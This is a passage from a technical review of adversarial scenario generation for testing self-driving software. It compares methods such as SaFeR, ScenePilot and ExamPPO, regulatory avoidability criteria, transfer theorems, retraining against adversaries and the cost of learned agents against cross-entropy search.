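| SaFeR | 76% | 87% |
| SaFeR without the feasibility limit | 83% | 53% |
| FREA, as rerun by Cui and colleagues | 54% | 72% |
| ADV-BMT, a rival generator | 92% | 32% |

On 1,000 scenarios from nuPlan, another driving dataset, SaFeR's figures were 76% and 80%. The feasibility limit helps, since removing it lowers the figure in the last column by 34 percentage points.

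The replayed ego would have hit anything placed in its path, so the 76% doesn't measure how often any driving software fails. If DiffusionPlanner avoids a collision, we know it was avoidable, but if it fails, the collision may have been unavoidable or the planner may have made a mistake. The paper doesn't say whether the last column counts only scenarios that caused a collision in the first stage. If it counts all of them, harmless scenarios raise the score. DiffusionPlanner also drove in part of the data used to learn the region, which may favour SaFeR.

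### ScenePilot and the edge of the ego's ability

For a tester, the most useful failures are those that the ego could physically avoid but its software fails to. Ruan and colleagues aim for these directly. They object that FREA's region depends on the controller. The region is defined independently of the controller, but an estimate learned from recorded drivers depends on those drivers. Ruan and colleagues instead calculate a feasibility score σ from speeds, distances and braking limits. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the required gap is mainly the difference between their stopping distances under full braking, which is the RSS safe distance with no response time.

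Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends heavily on the braking assumed. Ruan and colleagues let the ego brake at up to 3.0 m/s² and other cars at up to 4.0 m/s². At the speeds in the cut-in example, the ego then needs a gap of 137.5 m, which is its own stopping distance of 150 m minus the other car's 12.5 m. If it can brake at 8 m/s², as an ordinary car can on dry asphalt, it needs only 44 m. With the published settings, a collision that began 60 m behind a braking car could therefore count as physically unavoidable even though most cars could stop in time.

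The score compares the available and required distances both along and across the road:

$$\sigma = 1 - \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

Here x and y are the shortfalls in the two directions, each as a share of the required distance, after some allowance for steering or braking out of the way. A negative σ means the ego can't escape. Before the slow car starts to pull out, there is no sideways shortfall, so σ is 28/137.5, or 0.20, and the situation counts as feasible. σ turns negative only after the car has moved well across, because the score can't account for a lane change that hasn't begun.

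(The printed formula also needs a correction. A car straight ahead overlaps the ego sideways, which makes its sideways clearance negative and pushes σ below zero even at 100 m. Ruan and colleagues presumably handle this case separately in their code.)

A second network estimates φ, the risk that the ego vehicle will crash. The attacker learns to raise φ unless σ is below a threshold ε at the current or next step, in which case the update favours restoring feasibility. During training, ε cycles between 0 and 0.35, so the attacker practises with different safety margins.

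On the eight SafeBench scenario types in CARLA, three ego vehicles trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 89% of ScenePilot's scenes, against 83% for ChatScene, the best earlier method in the comparison. These scenes were selected as the ten most dangerous runs per route after 3,000 training episodes. The ego vehicles receive only the distance to the next waypoint, their speed, their turning rate and a yes-or-no signal for a vehicle in front, so they cannot detect a car approaching from the side.

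Replaying the same scenes with other driving programs is more informative. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenes against CARLA's autopilot and replayed them with seven driving programs. The autopilot crashed in 11% of the scenes, TransFuser, which uses cameras and other sensors, in 16%, and the rule-based BehaviorAgent in 77%. The three programs from the main test crashed in 57% to 88%. Since some programs got through most of the scenes without crashing, most of the collisions were avoidable.

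Retraining supports this. After one of the three egos trained on ScenePilot's scenes, its collision rate on routes kept aside for testing fell from 85% to 7%. However, Ruan and colleagues picked the version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route, so they could have picked a car that avoided collisions by stopping early.

### Realism limits and adjustable intensity

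A strict realism limit can hide the failures that a tester most needs to find. Recorded traffic contains few crashes, so a model trained on it will rate the driving that leads to crashes as unlikely. People do occasionally stop dead on a motorway or drive the wrong way down it. The human-like pedestrians at the zebra crossing, who were never hit in the first experiment, raise the same concern. Cui and colleagues' results show how sharp the effect can be:

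| Likely moves allowed | Collides with the replayed ego | DiffusionPlanner copes | Difference from real speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76% | 87% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79% | 82% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 81% | 80% | 0.517 |

Reducing the number of moves from 20 to 10 removed almost three-quarters of the collisions but barely made the speeds more realistic. A tester who had tried only 10 moves would have judged the ego car much more favorably.

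The best reply is to set the limit at several levels and record the level at which each failure first appears. Testers can then prioritize a failure found with 20 moves over one that needs 100, without discarding the second. ScenePilot's margin, ε, can serve the same purpose. For some of its scenarios, the collision rate during training fell from 38% with ε between 0 and 0.1 to 11% with ε between 0.2 and 0.3, and to zero at 0.35.

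Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, build the grading into the agent. Their method, ExamPPO, has a setting α between 0 and π/2, and the main part of the attacker's reward is

$$r = \sin(\alpha)\, r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\, r_{\text{eff}}$$

The first term rewards the attacker for slowing or blocking the ego, and the second for making progress itself. Separate terms cover collisions and leaving the road. The attacker also observes α, so one network can drive at every level. In the HighwayEnv simulator, three egos had these collision rates:

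| Ego | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| PPO with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

The scale is much less smooth than you would expect from the formula. The attacker loses 1 point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 but gains 1 point from level 3 upwards, which probably explains much of the jump. At levels 4 and 5, every ego crashes almost every time, so the test no longer separates good drivers from bad ones, and many of the collisions may be unavoidable. The difficulty of a level can also vary between tests. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the PPO ego crashed in 96% of runs at level 3, possibly because the traffic scenario was different.

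Guo and colleagues judge fault by a right-of-way rule taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). If the attacker enters the conflict area first and the ego, the car under test, doesn't yield, they count it as a decision failure by the ego. An attacker can exploit this rule by racing to get there first. The rule is fair only if the ego had time to see the attacker and stop, as they acknowledge. Their check doesn't appear strict, since the PPO ego's decision-failure rate equals its collision rate at every level of the graded test.

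### What regulators count as avoidable

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, forbids a system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a car that cuts in, it gives a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision at the moment of lane intrusion is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

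where v_rel is the closing speed. This is the time the system needs if it responds after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The other car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and that car must hold its speed.

An annex also describes a competent and careful human driver. This driver notices a car that has drifted 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 times gravity. With cars 1.8 m wide in lanes 3.6 m wide, the cut-in example gives these minimum gaps at the moment the slow car starts to move:

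| Standard | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Braking at 8 m/s² with no delay | 25 m |
| Braking at 8 m/s² after 0.3 s | 31 m |
| Regulation 157, cut-in formula | 66 m |
| Regulation 157, careful human driver | 69 m |

If the slow car pulls out 50 m ahead, a fast automated system can avoid the collision, but the cut-in formula doesn't require it to. A tester could therefore set aside a crash in this case when checking compliance, but should keep it when trying to improve the car.

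The formula also fits trained adversaries badly, because they often brake after cutting in. The regulation has a rule on braking lead cars, but it makes an exception when the lead car has just cut in too close. That leaves the general duty to prevent foreseeable collisions, which takes judgement to apply.

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based testing, also has criteria for whether a situation is reasonably foreseeable and whether a competent and careful driver could prevent the collision, which correspond to the second and third of the four questions. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems also uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark. Because it covers far more than lane keeping, it relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, audits and tests instead of one formula per manoeuvre.

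### A review for each failure

1. Replay the run and confirm that the failure happens again. Check the trace against the original specification and ado rules, using the smallest time step available.
2. Calculate the ado agent's accelerations, including speed multiplied by turning rate, and how fast they change. Reject the run if a real vehicle or person couldn't move that way.
3. Look for similar behaviour in recorded traffic or crash reports. If there is none, mark the failure as rare and keep it. Note the strictest realism limit at which it still appears.
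4. Find the moment when a competent driver could first have noticed the danger. Restart the run from there with the ado agent's movements fixed, and try full braking, swerving and both together. Use the braking and response time of the real car. One successful escape proves that the failure was avoidable.
5. If every escape fails, try a better planner and earlier starting points, then calculate the stopping distance by hand. Failed attempts alone don't prove that a collision was unavoidable. If the ego could have escaped only by slowing down before the danger appeared, ask whether a careful driver would have done so.
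6. Repeat any successful escape with the ado agent's policy switched on, since it may attack again. This second result says more about the strength of the agent than about the original failure.
7. Decide who broke a rule first, and separately whether the ego missed a chance to avoid the collision. Send the failure to the engineers if the ego did either, even when the other road user was mostly to blame.
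8. Report the number of failures in each category and the total number of runs. If nearly all of them turn out to be impossible or unavoidable, tighten the ado rules and retrain the agent.

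## Reusing the agent after the car's software changes

After engineers repair a fault, the tester needs to know whether the repair worked and whether it broke anything else. Qin and colleagues intend their trained agents for quick tests before a change is merged, with longer tests run overnight. A tester would train the ado agent once, freeze it, and run it against each new version of the ego.

In the car-following scenario, training a network for 233 episodes took just under two hours. Running 40 episodes with a frozen agent would take about 20 minutes on one machine, or five minutes on four. This saving is useful only if an agent trained against the old software can still find failures in the new version.

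Qin and colleagues offer three theorems in support. The first two cover new starting states with the same ego, and only the third covers a changed ego.

### Starting states with nearly the same value

Suppose the ado agent has learned the optimal value function V*, which gives the highest discounted reward that any policy could earn from each state. Starting from x₀, the agent keeps its rules and makes the ego fail by a margin τ, the robustness of the negated specification. Now take another starting state x₀′ whose value differs from that of x₀ by less than δ. If δ is less than γ^T|ρ_min|, where T is the length of the episode and ρ_min is the lower limit on robustness, the agent keeps its rules from x₀′ too, and

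$$\rho(\neg\psi_{\text{ego}},\, s(x_0')) \;\ge\; \tau - \frac{\delta}{\gamma^T}$$

The proof depends on the agent receiving its whole reward at the end, so the value of x₀ is γ^Tτ, the final margin discounted over T steps. If the agent broke a rule when starting from x₀′, the value there would be −γ^T|ρ_min| or lower (after correcting a sign error in the published penalty), and the two values would differ by more than the allowed δ. The agent therefore follows its rules from both states. Both values are then discounted margins, and dividing their difference by γ^T gives the difference between the margins.

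With γ = 0.99 and T = 20, γ^T is about 0.818. If the ego fails from x₀ by 0.156 m and the value of x₀′ is 0.05 lower than that of x₀, the ego fails from x₀′ by at least 0.095 m.

The theorem is correct but adds little. A tester who knows V*(x₀′) can check its sign without using the known failure at x₀, because a positive value already means that the optimal agent makes the ego fail from x₀′.

The theorem also defines nearness by value, although Qin and colleagues describe the result as transfer to "nearby initial configurations". If the ego can barely stop in time from one starting distance, starting half a metre closer may lead to a crash and so have a very different value. Two very different starting states can also have the same value.

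### When the value function is approximate

In practice, training stops before it reaches V*. Let V_k be the value function after k rounds of training, and let α be its largest error in any state. If V_k differs by at most β between x₀ and x₀′, the true values differ by at most 2α + β, because V_k can be wrong by α at each end. The guaranteed margin becomes

$$\tau - \frac{2\alpha + \beta}{\gamma^T}$$

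The tester can get β from the network, but nobody knows α for a deep network. Value iteration, an older method that updates every state in turn, has a known error, but Qin and colleagues point out that it doesn't scale to problems with many states.

There is also a gap between the formula and the agent. The formula bounds the optimal value of x₀′, which is what a perfect adversary would achieve there. The tester has a trained adversary that picks its actions using the imperfect V_k, and small errors can make it pick the wrong ones. Singh and Yee bounded the resulting loss in 1994, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates their result:

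$$\max_x \big[V^*(x) - V_\pi(x)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha$$

Here π is the greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best according to V_k. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 198. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for a wider class of agents that also account for risk.

Adding this loss gives a guarantee for the trained agent:

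$$\tau - \frac{200\,\alpha + \beta}{\gamma^T}$$

For a car-following failure with a margin of 0.156 m, α would have to be below about 0.0006 even if β were zero. The values are in discounted metres, so the network would have to predict the outcome to within 0.6 mm from every state. Because an episode lasts only 20 steps, losses can't build up indefinitely. Repeating the argument for 20 steps lowers the factor from 198 to about 36 and raises the permitted error to about 3 mm, but that limit is still far too strict to check.

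The survey calls the bound "pessimistic but finite", and most trained agents probably lose much less than the bound allows. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use. The value function may still predict well where the agent will succeed, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

### When the ego itself changes

For a new version of the ego, Qin and colleagues use a relation called an ε-approximate bisimulation. It pairs states of the old system with states of the new one, where a system means the ego, the ado agents and the road together. The pairs must meet two conditions:

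- The two states in a pair are at most ε apart.
- If the ado agent takes the same action in both systems, any state that one system can reach next has a partner among the states that the other can reach.

Two runs that start in paired states and use the same actions therefore stay within ε of each other. The theorem also requires the quantities in the formula, such as the distance between the cars, to differ by at most ε between the two runs. If the ego failed by a margin of τ in the old system and ε is less than τ, it fails in the new one too.

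The relation assumes that the agent takes the same actions, but the new ego puts the policy in a slightly different state, where it may pick a different one. For example, a lead car's policy might be to brake when the ego is within 12 m. At some step the old ego is 11.98 m away, so the lead car brakes, but the new ego is 12.02 m away, so the lead car holds its speed. This 4 cm difference changes the action, and the relation guarantees nothing from then on.

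The proof covers a replay of the recorded actions, which is the open-loop list that Qin and colleagues reject as too fragile for pre-merge tests. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a policy over that list. It would apply to a policy that provably picks the same action in both states of every pair.

The permitted change is also very small. In the car-following test, a collision violates the specification by at most about 0.16 m, so ε has to be smaller than that. If a new ego brakes just 0.1 m/s² harder than the old one, their positions differ by more than 0.16 m after 1.8 seconds. Some controllers correct such differences, but someone would have to prove this for the whole system, including CARLA's vehicle physics, which would take much longer than running the frozen agent against the new software.

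ε must also be smaller than the narrowest margin by which the ado agent kept its rules, though the theorem as printed doesn't clearly require this. For example, if the lead car stayed above its minimum speed by only 0.05 m/s, a change of 0.1 m/s could make the new run invalid even though the ego still fails.

### Tests on the grid

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the pursuit game. Qin and colleagues trained one pursuer on a 4×4 grid against an ego that moves two cells at a time, then changed the grid or the ego without retraining. The rates below are shares of all possible starting positions from which the pursuer caught the ego:

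| Grid | Cells the ego moves per step | Trained pursuer | One random pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 (as in training) | 2 | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 2×2 | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5×5 | 2 | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10×10 | 2 | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| 4×4 | 1 | 67.9% | 7.1% |
| 4×4 | 3 | 72.5% | 2.9% |
| 4×4 | 4 | 72.5% | 2.9% |

The random pursuer in the table was weaker than average. Ten random pursuers averaged 9.8% on the training grid and twenty averaged 10.2%, so it is fairer to compare the trained pursuer's 68% on that grid with about 10%. The trained pursuer still did far better than chance on the unfamiliar grids, including the 10×10 grid, where it caught the ego from 917 of 9,900 starting positions.

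The fall from 68% to 9% could mean that the policy transfers badly or that the larger grid is harder for any pursuer. An exhaustive search could settle this, since the ego follows fixed rules and there are only 9,900 starting positions, but Qin and colleagues don't report one. In another experiment, they trained a pursuer directly on a 10×10 grid and found 100 failures from 100 starting positions. The ego in that experiment moved only one cell at a time, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that retraining would have raised the 9% considerably.

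The changes in step size are a weaker test than they appear. On a 4×4 grid, a move of four cells always ends outside the grid, and a move of three stays inside only if it goes from one edge to the opposite edge. A "faster" ego may therefore have been less able to move, which would explain why the pursuer caught it more often. With steps of either one or two cells, the pursuer caught the ego from 163 of 240 starting positions. Perhaps the policy gets stuck from the same 77 positions whatever the ego does.

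Qin and colleagues used the pursuer trained on the 10×10 grid to test whether states with similar values have similar outcomes. They picked five failures and looked up every starting position whose value was within δ of each. For the four failures that met the theorem's conditions, 97.4% of these positions also led to capture at δ = 1, and 100% did at δ = 0.01. The two rates are close, and without the capture rate over all starting positions, it's hard to say how much the value function contributed.

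The remaining grid test is closest to the theorem about a changed ego. Qin and colleagues divided each cell of a 10×10 grid into 3×3 or 5×5 smaller cells. The ego moved on the fine grid, while the pursuer used the action its policy gave for the large cell it was in. This avoids the problem with the theorem, because small differences in position within a large cell can't change the pursuer's action. The pursuer caught the ego from 89% of sampled starting positions with 3×3 cells and from 78% with 5×5. This is good evidence that a coarse policy can still work in a finer simulation. The rates are below 100%, though, and we can't check whether the condition ε < τ held without the margins of the original captures.

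None of the grid tests compares the frozen policy with a replay of recorded moves, although the case for policies rests on that comparison.

### What the car-following results show

The final version of the work has a larger test in CARLA. Qin and colleagues took a starting state from which the lead car had caused a failure, sampled other starting states whose value differed by at most β, and ran the frozen lead car from each. Here γ is 0.99 and T is 20:

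| β | Guaranteed margin | Average margin | Starting states | Ego failed | Ego didn't fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.129 | 1,225 | 1,192 (97.3%) | 33 |
| 0.2 | −0.089 | 0.100 | 1,633 | 1,565 (95.8%) | 68 |
| 0.5 | −0.455 | 0.048 | 1,883 | 1,565 (83.1%) | 318 |
| 1 | −1.067 | −0.293 | 3,159 | 1,565 (49.5%) | 1,594 |
| 2 | −2.289 | −0.401 | 3,571 | 1,565 (43.8%) | 2,006 |

The guaranteed margins imply that τ − 2α/γ^T = 0.156 m. Because a collision gives a τ of at most about 0.16 m, Qin and colleagues evidently set α, the error of a deep network, to zero or nearly zero.

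Even then, the guaranteed margin is positive only for β below about 0.13. In the four lower rows it is negative, so the ego could pass the test without contradicting the theorem. The theorem guarantees failure only in the top row, where the ego should have failed from all 1,225 starting states but didn't fail from 33 of them. An error of just 0.014 in the value function would remove the guarantee, as would a lead car that doesn't always choose the best action.

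Qin and colleagues say that the table demonstrates the theorem because the average margin is above the bound in every row. But the theorem bounds the margin from each state, and an average can stay above the bound while the margins from some states fall below it.

The table is much better evidence for the value function as a guide. The number of failures stays at exactly 1,565 from β = 0.2 upwards, so each row almost certainly includes all the states in the row above. Subtracting neighbouring rows separates the states into bands:

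| Difference in value | Starting states | Ego failed | Margin predicted from the value | Average margin measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,225 | 97.3% | 0.034 to 0.156 | 0.129 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 408 | 91.4% | −0.089 to 0.034 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 250 | 0% | −0.455 to −0.089 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1,276 | 0% | −1.067 to −0.455 | −0.80 |
| 1 to 2 | 412 | 0% | −2.289 to −1.067 | −1.23 |

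(The predictions treat every difference as a fall in value, since no start can be worth much more than one that leads to a collision.)

All five averages lie within the predicted range. A tester who predicted failure whenever the difference was below 0.2 would have been right for 98% of the 3,571 states and would have missed no failures. This is strong accuracy for a network trained on a few hours of simulation, so a tester can use the values to choose the most promising starting states for a short test.

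One column that I have left out of the first table needs a correction.

Qin and colleagues label these figures standard deviations of the margin, but the 0.197 printed for β = 1 cannot be one. Half the margins are above zero and the average margin is −0.293, so the standard deviation must be at least 0.29. The figures make sense as variances.

The test is limited because it starts from a single known failure. Qin and colleagues mention other failing states with no failing neighbours of similar value, which they attribute to incomplete training. A more important limit is that the ego's controller stayed the same throughout. The table shows that the lead car copes with new starting states, but none of the published CARLA tests runs a frozen lead car against changed software, which is what the method is for.

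### Carrying knowledge from one version to the next

A tester can also use the old agent as a starting point for a new one. The obvious way is to fine-tune it by continuing to train its network against the updated car. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, found that fine-tuning often produced worse results than training from scratch. This is an example of negative transfer, in which earlier training hinders new learning.

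They instead combine all the old agents with a new one, using a method called attend, adapt and transfer. The estimated values of the adversary's possible actions in state s are

$$\hat{Q}(s) = w_0(s)\,\hat{Q}_{\text{new}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,\hat{Q}_i(s)$$

where Q̂ᵢ comes from the agent trained against version i, Q̂_new is a network learning from scratch, and the weights add up to 1. A further network learns the weights, which depend on the state. If an old agent values braking at 0.3 and the new network values it at 0.1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.26. In states where the old agent has become misleading, its weight can fall towards zero.

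How much an old agent helps should depend on how the ego has changed. Corso and Kochenderfer distinguish an ego that improves from version to version from a set of about equally good egos that behave differently. Their driving test has a rule-based car with a blind spot and a pedestrian who crosses at a junction. In the improving series, the blind spot always points the same way but shrinks from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. At a distance of 20 m, its width falls from about 10.7 m to 2.1 m. The pedestrian has to walk more precisely to stay hidden, but the old route is still roughly right.

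For the other series, Corso and Kochenderfer chose nine cars whose blind spots differed so much that the best attack on one often worked badly on another. The pedestrian can't reuse its old route against these cars, but the idea of staying in the blind spot still applies. They therefore let the program learn a linear transformation of the state that goes into each old agent, and another of the action values that come out. This could in principle turn an attack from the left into one from the right.

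They conclude that transfer can improve the adversary's performance at both the start and end of training, and can reduce the number of training steps. The method still requires training against every new version, so it suits overnight tests better than pre-merge ones. It also keeps an old network for each version, so a team that merges changes every day would soon have to discard some of these networks.

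### Retraining the ego against its adversary

If the ego is a neural network, engineers can repair it by training it against the agent that made it fail. Doreste and colleagues' ego learned to avoid all collisions this way, but only by driving at minimum speed. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) shows that the result also depends on the choice of adversary.

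They put two camera-driven egos and one adversarial car at a T-junction in CARLA. One adversary earned a large reward for collisions, and another earned a small reward for driving off the road or out of its lane. Each trained for 101 episodes against one ego, then drove against both. The egos then retrained with the adversary frozen. The table gives the error rate within an episode, averaged over 50 test episodes:

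| | No adversary | Off-road adversary, before retraining | After | Collision-seeking adversary, before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego 1, collisions with cars | 0% | 55% | 8% | 19% | 26% |
| Ego 2, collisions with cars | 0% | 40% | 7% | 10% | 39% |
| Ego 1, off-road errors | 9% | 91% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Ego 2, off-road errors | 28% | 97% | 17% | 38% | 21% |

Retraining against the off-road adversary reduced every error in the table, but retraining against the collision-seeking one increased collisions between cars. Sharif and Marijan think the ego cars learned little from deliberate collisions because they usually couldn't recover from them, which fits the earlier concern about unavoidable failures.

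The percentages may overstate the improvement. With the off-road adversary, the time to the first collision rose from about 14 seconds before retraining to about 15 seconds after it. Sharif and Marijan say that the retrained egos recovered after the first collision and drove on safely, so part of the gain may come from shorter collisions rather than fewer. They left retraining the adversary to future work, so it is unclear whether the egos became safer in general or only learned to handle one opponent.

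The experiment also gives modest evidence that an adversary can be reused, since one trained against a single ego disrupted both. But the egos sometimes hit each other, so their failures weren't independent. An adversary that leaves the road would also break most sensible rules for ado behavior.

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) select attacks that the self-driving car can learn from. They first have a rule-based expert, which is given the other cars' future movements, drive through each candidate attack. An attack counts as resolvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then tune the attack generator to produce resolvable attacks more often. This reduced the number of unresolvable attacks from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1% of all attacks.

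A second network predicts how likely the current ego is to succeed in each scenario, and training favours the scenarios in which it will probably fail. The crash rates after training were:

| Training scenarios | Crashes in normal traffic | Crashes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Resolvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.8% | 33.3% |
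| Resolvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The full method reached a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic with 40.6% fewer training steps than training with ordinary attacks did. Most of the gain in normal traffic came from choosing scenarios by predicted failure. Removing unresolvable attacks gave a gain of 1.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. A small gain is expected, since 96% of the attacks were already resolvable. The retrained car still crashed in almost a third of the attacks, so it needs testing as much as the original did.

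### When to retrain the ado agent

When a frozen agent stops finding failures, either the engineers have repaired the fault or the agent no longer suits the new ego. A pre-merge test can't distinguish the two, but running the agent against the old and new versions from the same starting states makes the result easier to interpret:

| Result with the new version | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
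| It fails about as often as the old one | The fault is still there | Send the traces to the engineers, and keep the agent |
| It fails more often | The change made the ego worse | Hold the merge |
| It fails much less often | The fault is repaired, or the agent is out of date | Allow the merge if the other tests pass, and retrain overnight |
| The agent breaks its own rules more often | It is meeting states that it didn't learn to handle | Discard those runs and retrain |
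| The old version no longer fails either | The simulator or the test set-up has changed | Find the cause before judging the new version |

Sixty episodes take half an hour on one machine, but even if none ends in a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. Even a true rate of zero would apply only to the weaknesses that the agent has learned to exploit. A lead car that learned to brake suddenly may never expose a new fault in how the ego pulls away from a standstill, so the tester should retrain the agent at regular intervals even if the old one still succeeds.

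Some changes call for retraining the agent at once. A new specification or new ado rules change the reward, and a different time step or set of actions changes the effect of the policy's outputs. A deliberate repair to the car also calls for retraining, because the old agent trained on a weakness that should now be gone.

A tester could check smaller changes without running the simulator by adapting Mei and colleagues' method. They describe an ego by its "behavioural fingerprint", the acceleration and steering it chooses in 149 stored situations, and use this fingerprint to follow a policy as it learns. The tester would give the old and new software the same stored situations and compare their outputs. The largest difference matters more than the average, since a change that delays braking in one dangerous situation barely affects an average over 149. The stored situations should therefore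 include the moments just before every known failure.

One machine can run about 960 car-following episodes in eight hours overnight, enough for four training runs of 233 episodes each. Given Corso and Kochenderfer's results, it makes sense to start two runs from the old network and two from scratch, then keep whichever agent causes the most lawful failures. The old agents should also stay in the test set, because a later change may bring back a fault that only they can expose.

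## Deciding when a learned agent is worth its cost

A learned agent needs hours of training before it is much use, and a tester could spend those hours on a simpler search that can find failures from the start. Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many failures the tester needs, how quickly the simpler search finds them, and how much the failures differ.

### What to compare

Failures per simulation is an easy figure to report, but it ignores training and the time each simulation takes. Failures per hour, with training included, is closer to the real cost. Suppose training takes C hours and the agent then causes λ_a failures per hour, while a rival method causes λ_r per hour from the start. The agent catches up when each method has found

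$$F = \frac{C}{1/\lambda_r - 1/\lambda_a}$$

failures. In the car-following test, training took about two hours, and one machine ran 120 episodes an hour. If the trained lead car makes the ego fail in 60% of episodes and a random one does so in 10%, the trained car catches up after 29 failures. If the random car manages 40%, catching up takes 288. A trained agent that finds fewer failures per hour than its rival never catches up. Failures found during training lower these numbers a little, and reusing the agent on later versions of the ego spreads the training cost.

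The failure rate under random testing is therefore worth measuring first. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) runs each program under test on 1,000 random configurations, then keeps the programs with low failure rates, because a program that fails often would hide the differences between testing methods. The CARLA driving program in that study had a failure rate of 7.2%. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on such a rate is about 1.6 percentage points.

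The failures' variety (how many different faults they expose) and quality (whether they are realistic, avoidable and the ego's fault) also matter. Both affect how much time engineers need. Reviewing 500 failures at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, which may cost more than the simulations.

### The rival methods

Random sampling draws starting positions, speeds and manoeuvres from fixed ranges without using earlier results. Cross-entropy search might try 100 random settings, keep the ten most dangerous, and draw the next 100 from a distribution fitted to those ten. Evolutionary search mixes and alters the best settings to produce the next generation. Fuzzing makes small changes to earlier test inputs and keeps the promising ones. Many driving fuzzers use evolutionary search, so the two categories overlap.

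These methods usually return settings for one scenario. If the result is a recorded trajectory, it is as fragile as the fixed list of moves in the pursuit game. But a search can also set up scenarios in which other cars react to the ego car using hand-written rules.

### Soft actor-critic against cross-entropy search

Chang, Vargas and colleagues compared the two methods on a multi-lane highway and in a platoon, a line of cars in one lane. The attacker had to make the cars behind it crash while staying safe itself. The counts are averages over four repetitions, and the last column follows from the other two:

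| Road | Method | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-lane | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |
| Multi-lane | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Platoon | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |

Chang, Vargas and colleagues correctly conclude that soft actor-critic uses samples more efficiently on the multi-lane road. The gap of 37 failures is well above the variation between repetitions. But each simulation took over three times as long with soft actor-critic, so it found only 0.021 failures per second, compared with 0.054 for cross-entropy search.

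It's unclear whether the 1,000 simulations include training. If training took another 10,000, soft actor-critic would need to find about 4,900 failures before it had used fewer simulations than cross-entropy search. It would still take more hours, however many failures it found.

In the platoon, cross-entropy search beat soft actor-critic on both measures. It tunes the parameters of a manoeuvre that someone has already written, which Chang, Vargas and colleagues suggest partly explains the result. Soft actor-critic has no such template and must learn to steer and accelerate from 346 lidar values. A tester who already knows roughly what the dangerous manoeuvre looks like can write a template and skip that learning.

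The scores for coverage and quality are mixed:

| Measure | Better if | Multi-lane, soft actor-critic | Multi-lane, cross-entropy | Platoon, soft actor-critic | Platoon, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Lower | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| Dispersion | Lower | 0.830 | 0.852 | 0.903 | 0.954 |
| Risk | Higher | 0.402 | 0.233 | 0.113 | 0.174 |
| Divergence from normal driving | Lower | 0.009 ± 0.171 | 0.087 ± 0.150 | 0.883 ± 0.614 | 1.067 ± 0.767 |

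Discrepancy measures how unevenly the failures are spread over features such as the time until the collision, and dispersion measures the largest gap they leave. Risk combines features such as braking and speed at impact.

In the platoon, soft actor-critic did better on both coverage measures with a fifth as many failures, which counts in its favour. But on the multi-lane road its discrepancy was 60% higher. The only figures cited for the conclusion that it performs "slightly better in terms of coverage" are those from the platoon.

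The claim that it finds more realistic failures is even weaker. It is based on the divergence scores, and both gaps are much smaller than one standard deviation. One of these standard deviations is also too large for a true divergence, which can't be negative. Four non-negative numbers with an average of 0.009 have a standard deviation of at most 0.018, a tenth of the reported figure, so some of the estimates were probably negative.

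Speeding up the simulator may be an easier way to improve testing than improving the search. Chang, Vargas and colleagues started the simulator once and kept it running, which raised the number of steps per second by 83% on their smallest map but by only 6% on the largest.

### A replication that changed the result

Haq and colleagues reported in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) that their method, MORLOT, found more requirement violations than random testing. They tested the TransFuser driving system in the CARLA simulator. MORLOT controls the vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and keeps a separate Q-table for each of six requirements, such as not hitting the pedestrian.

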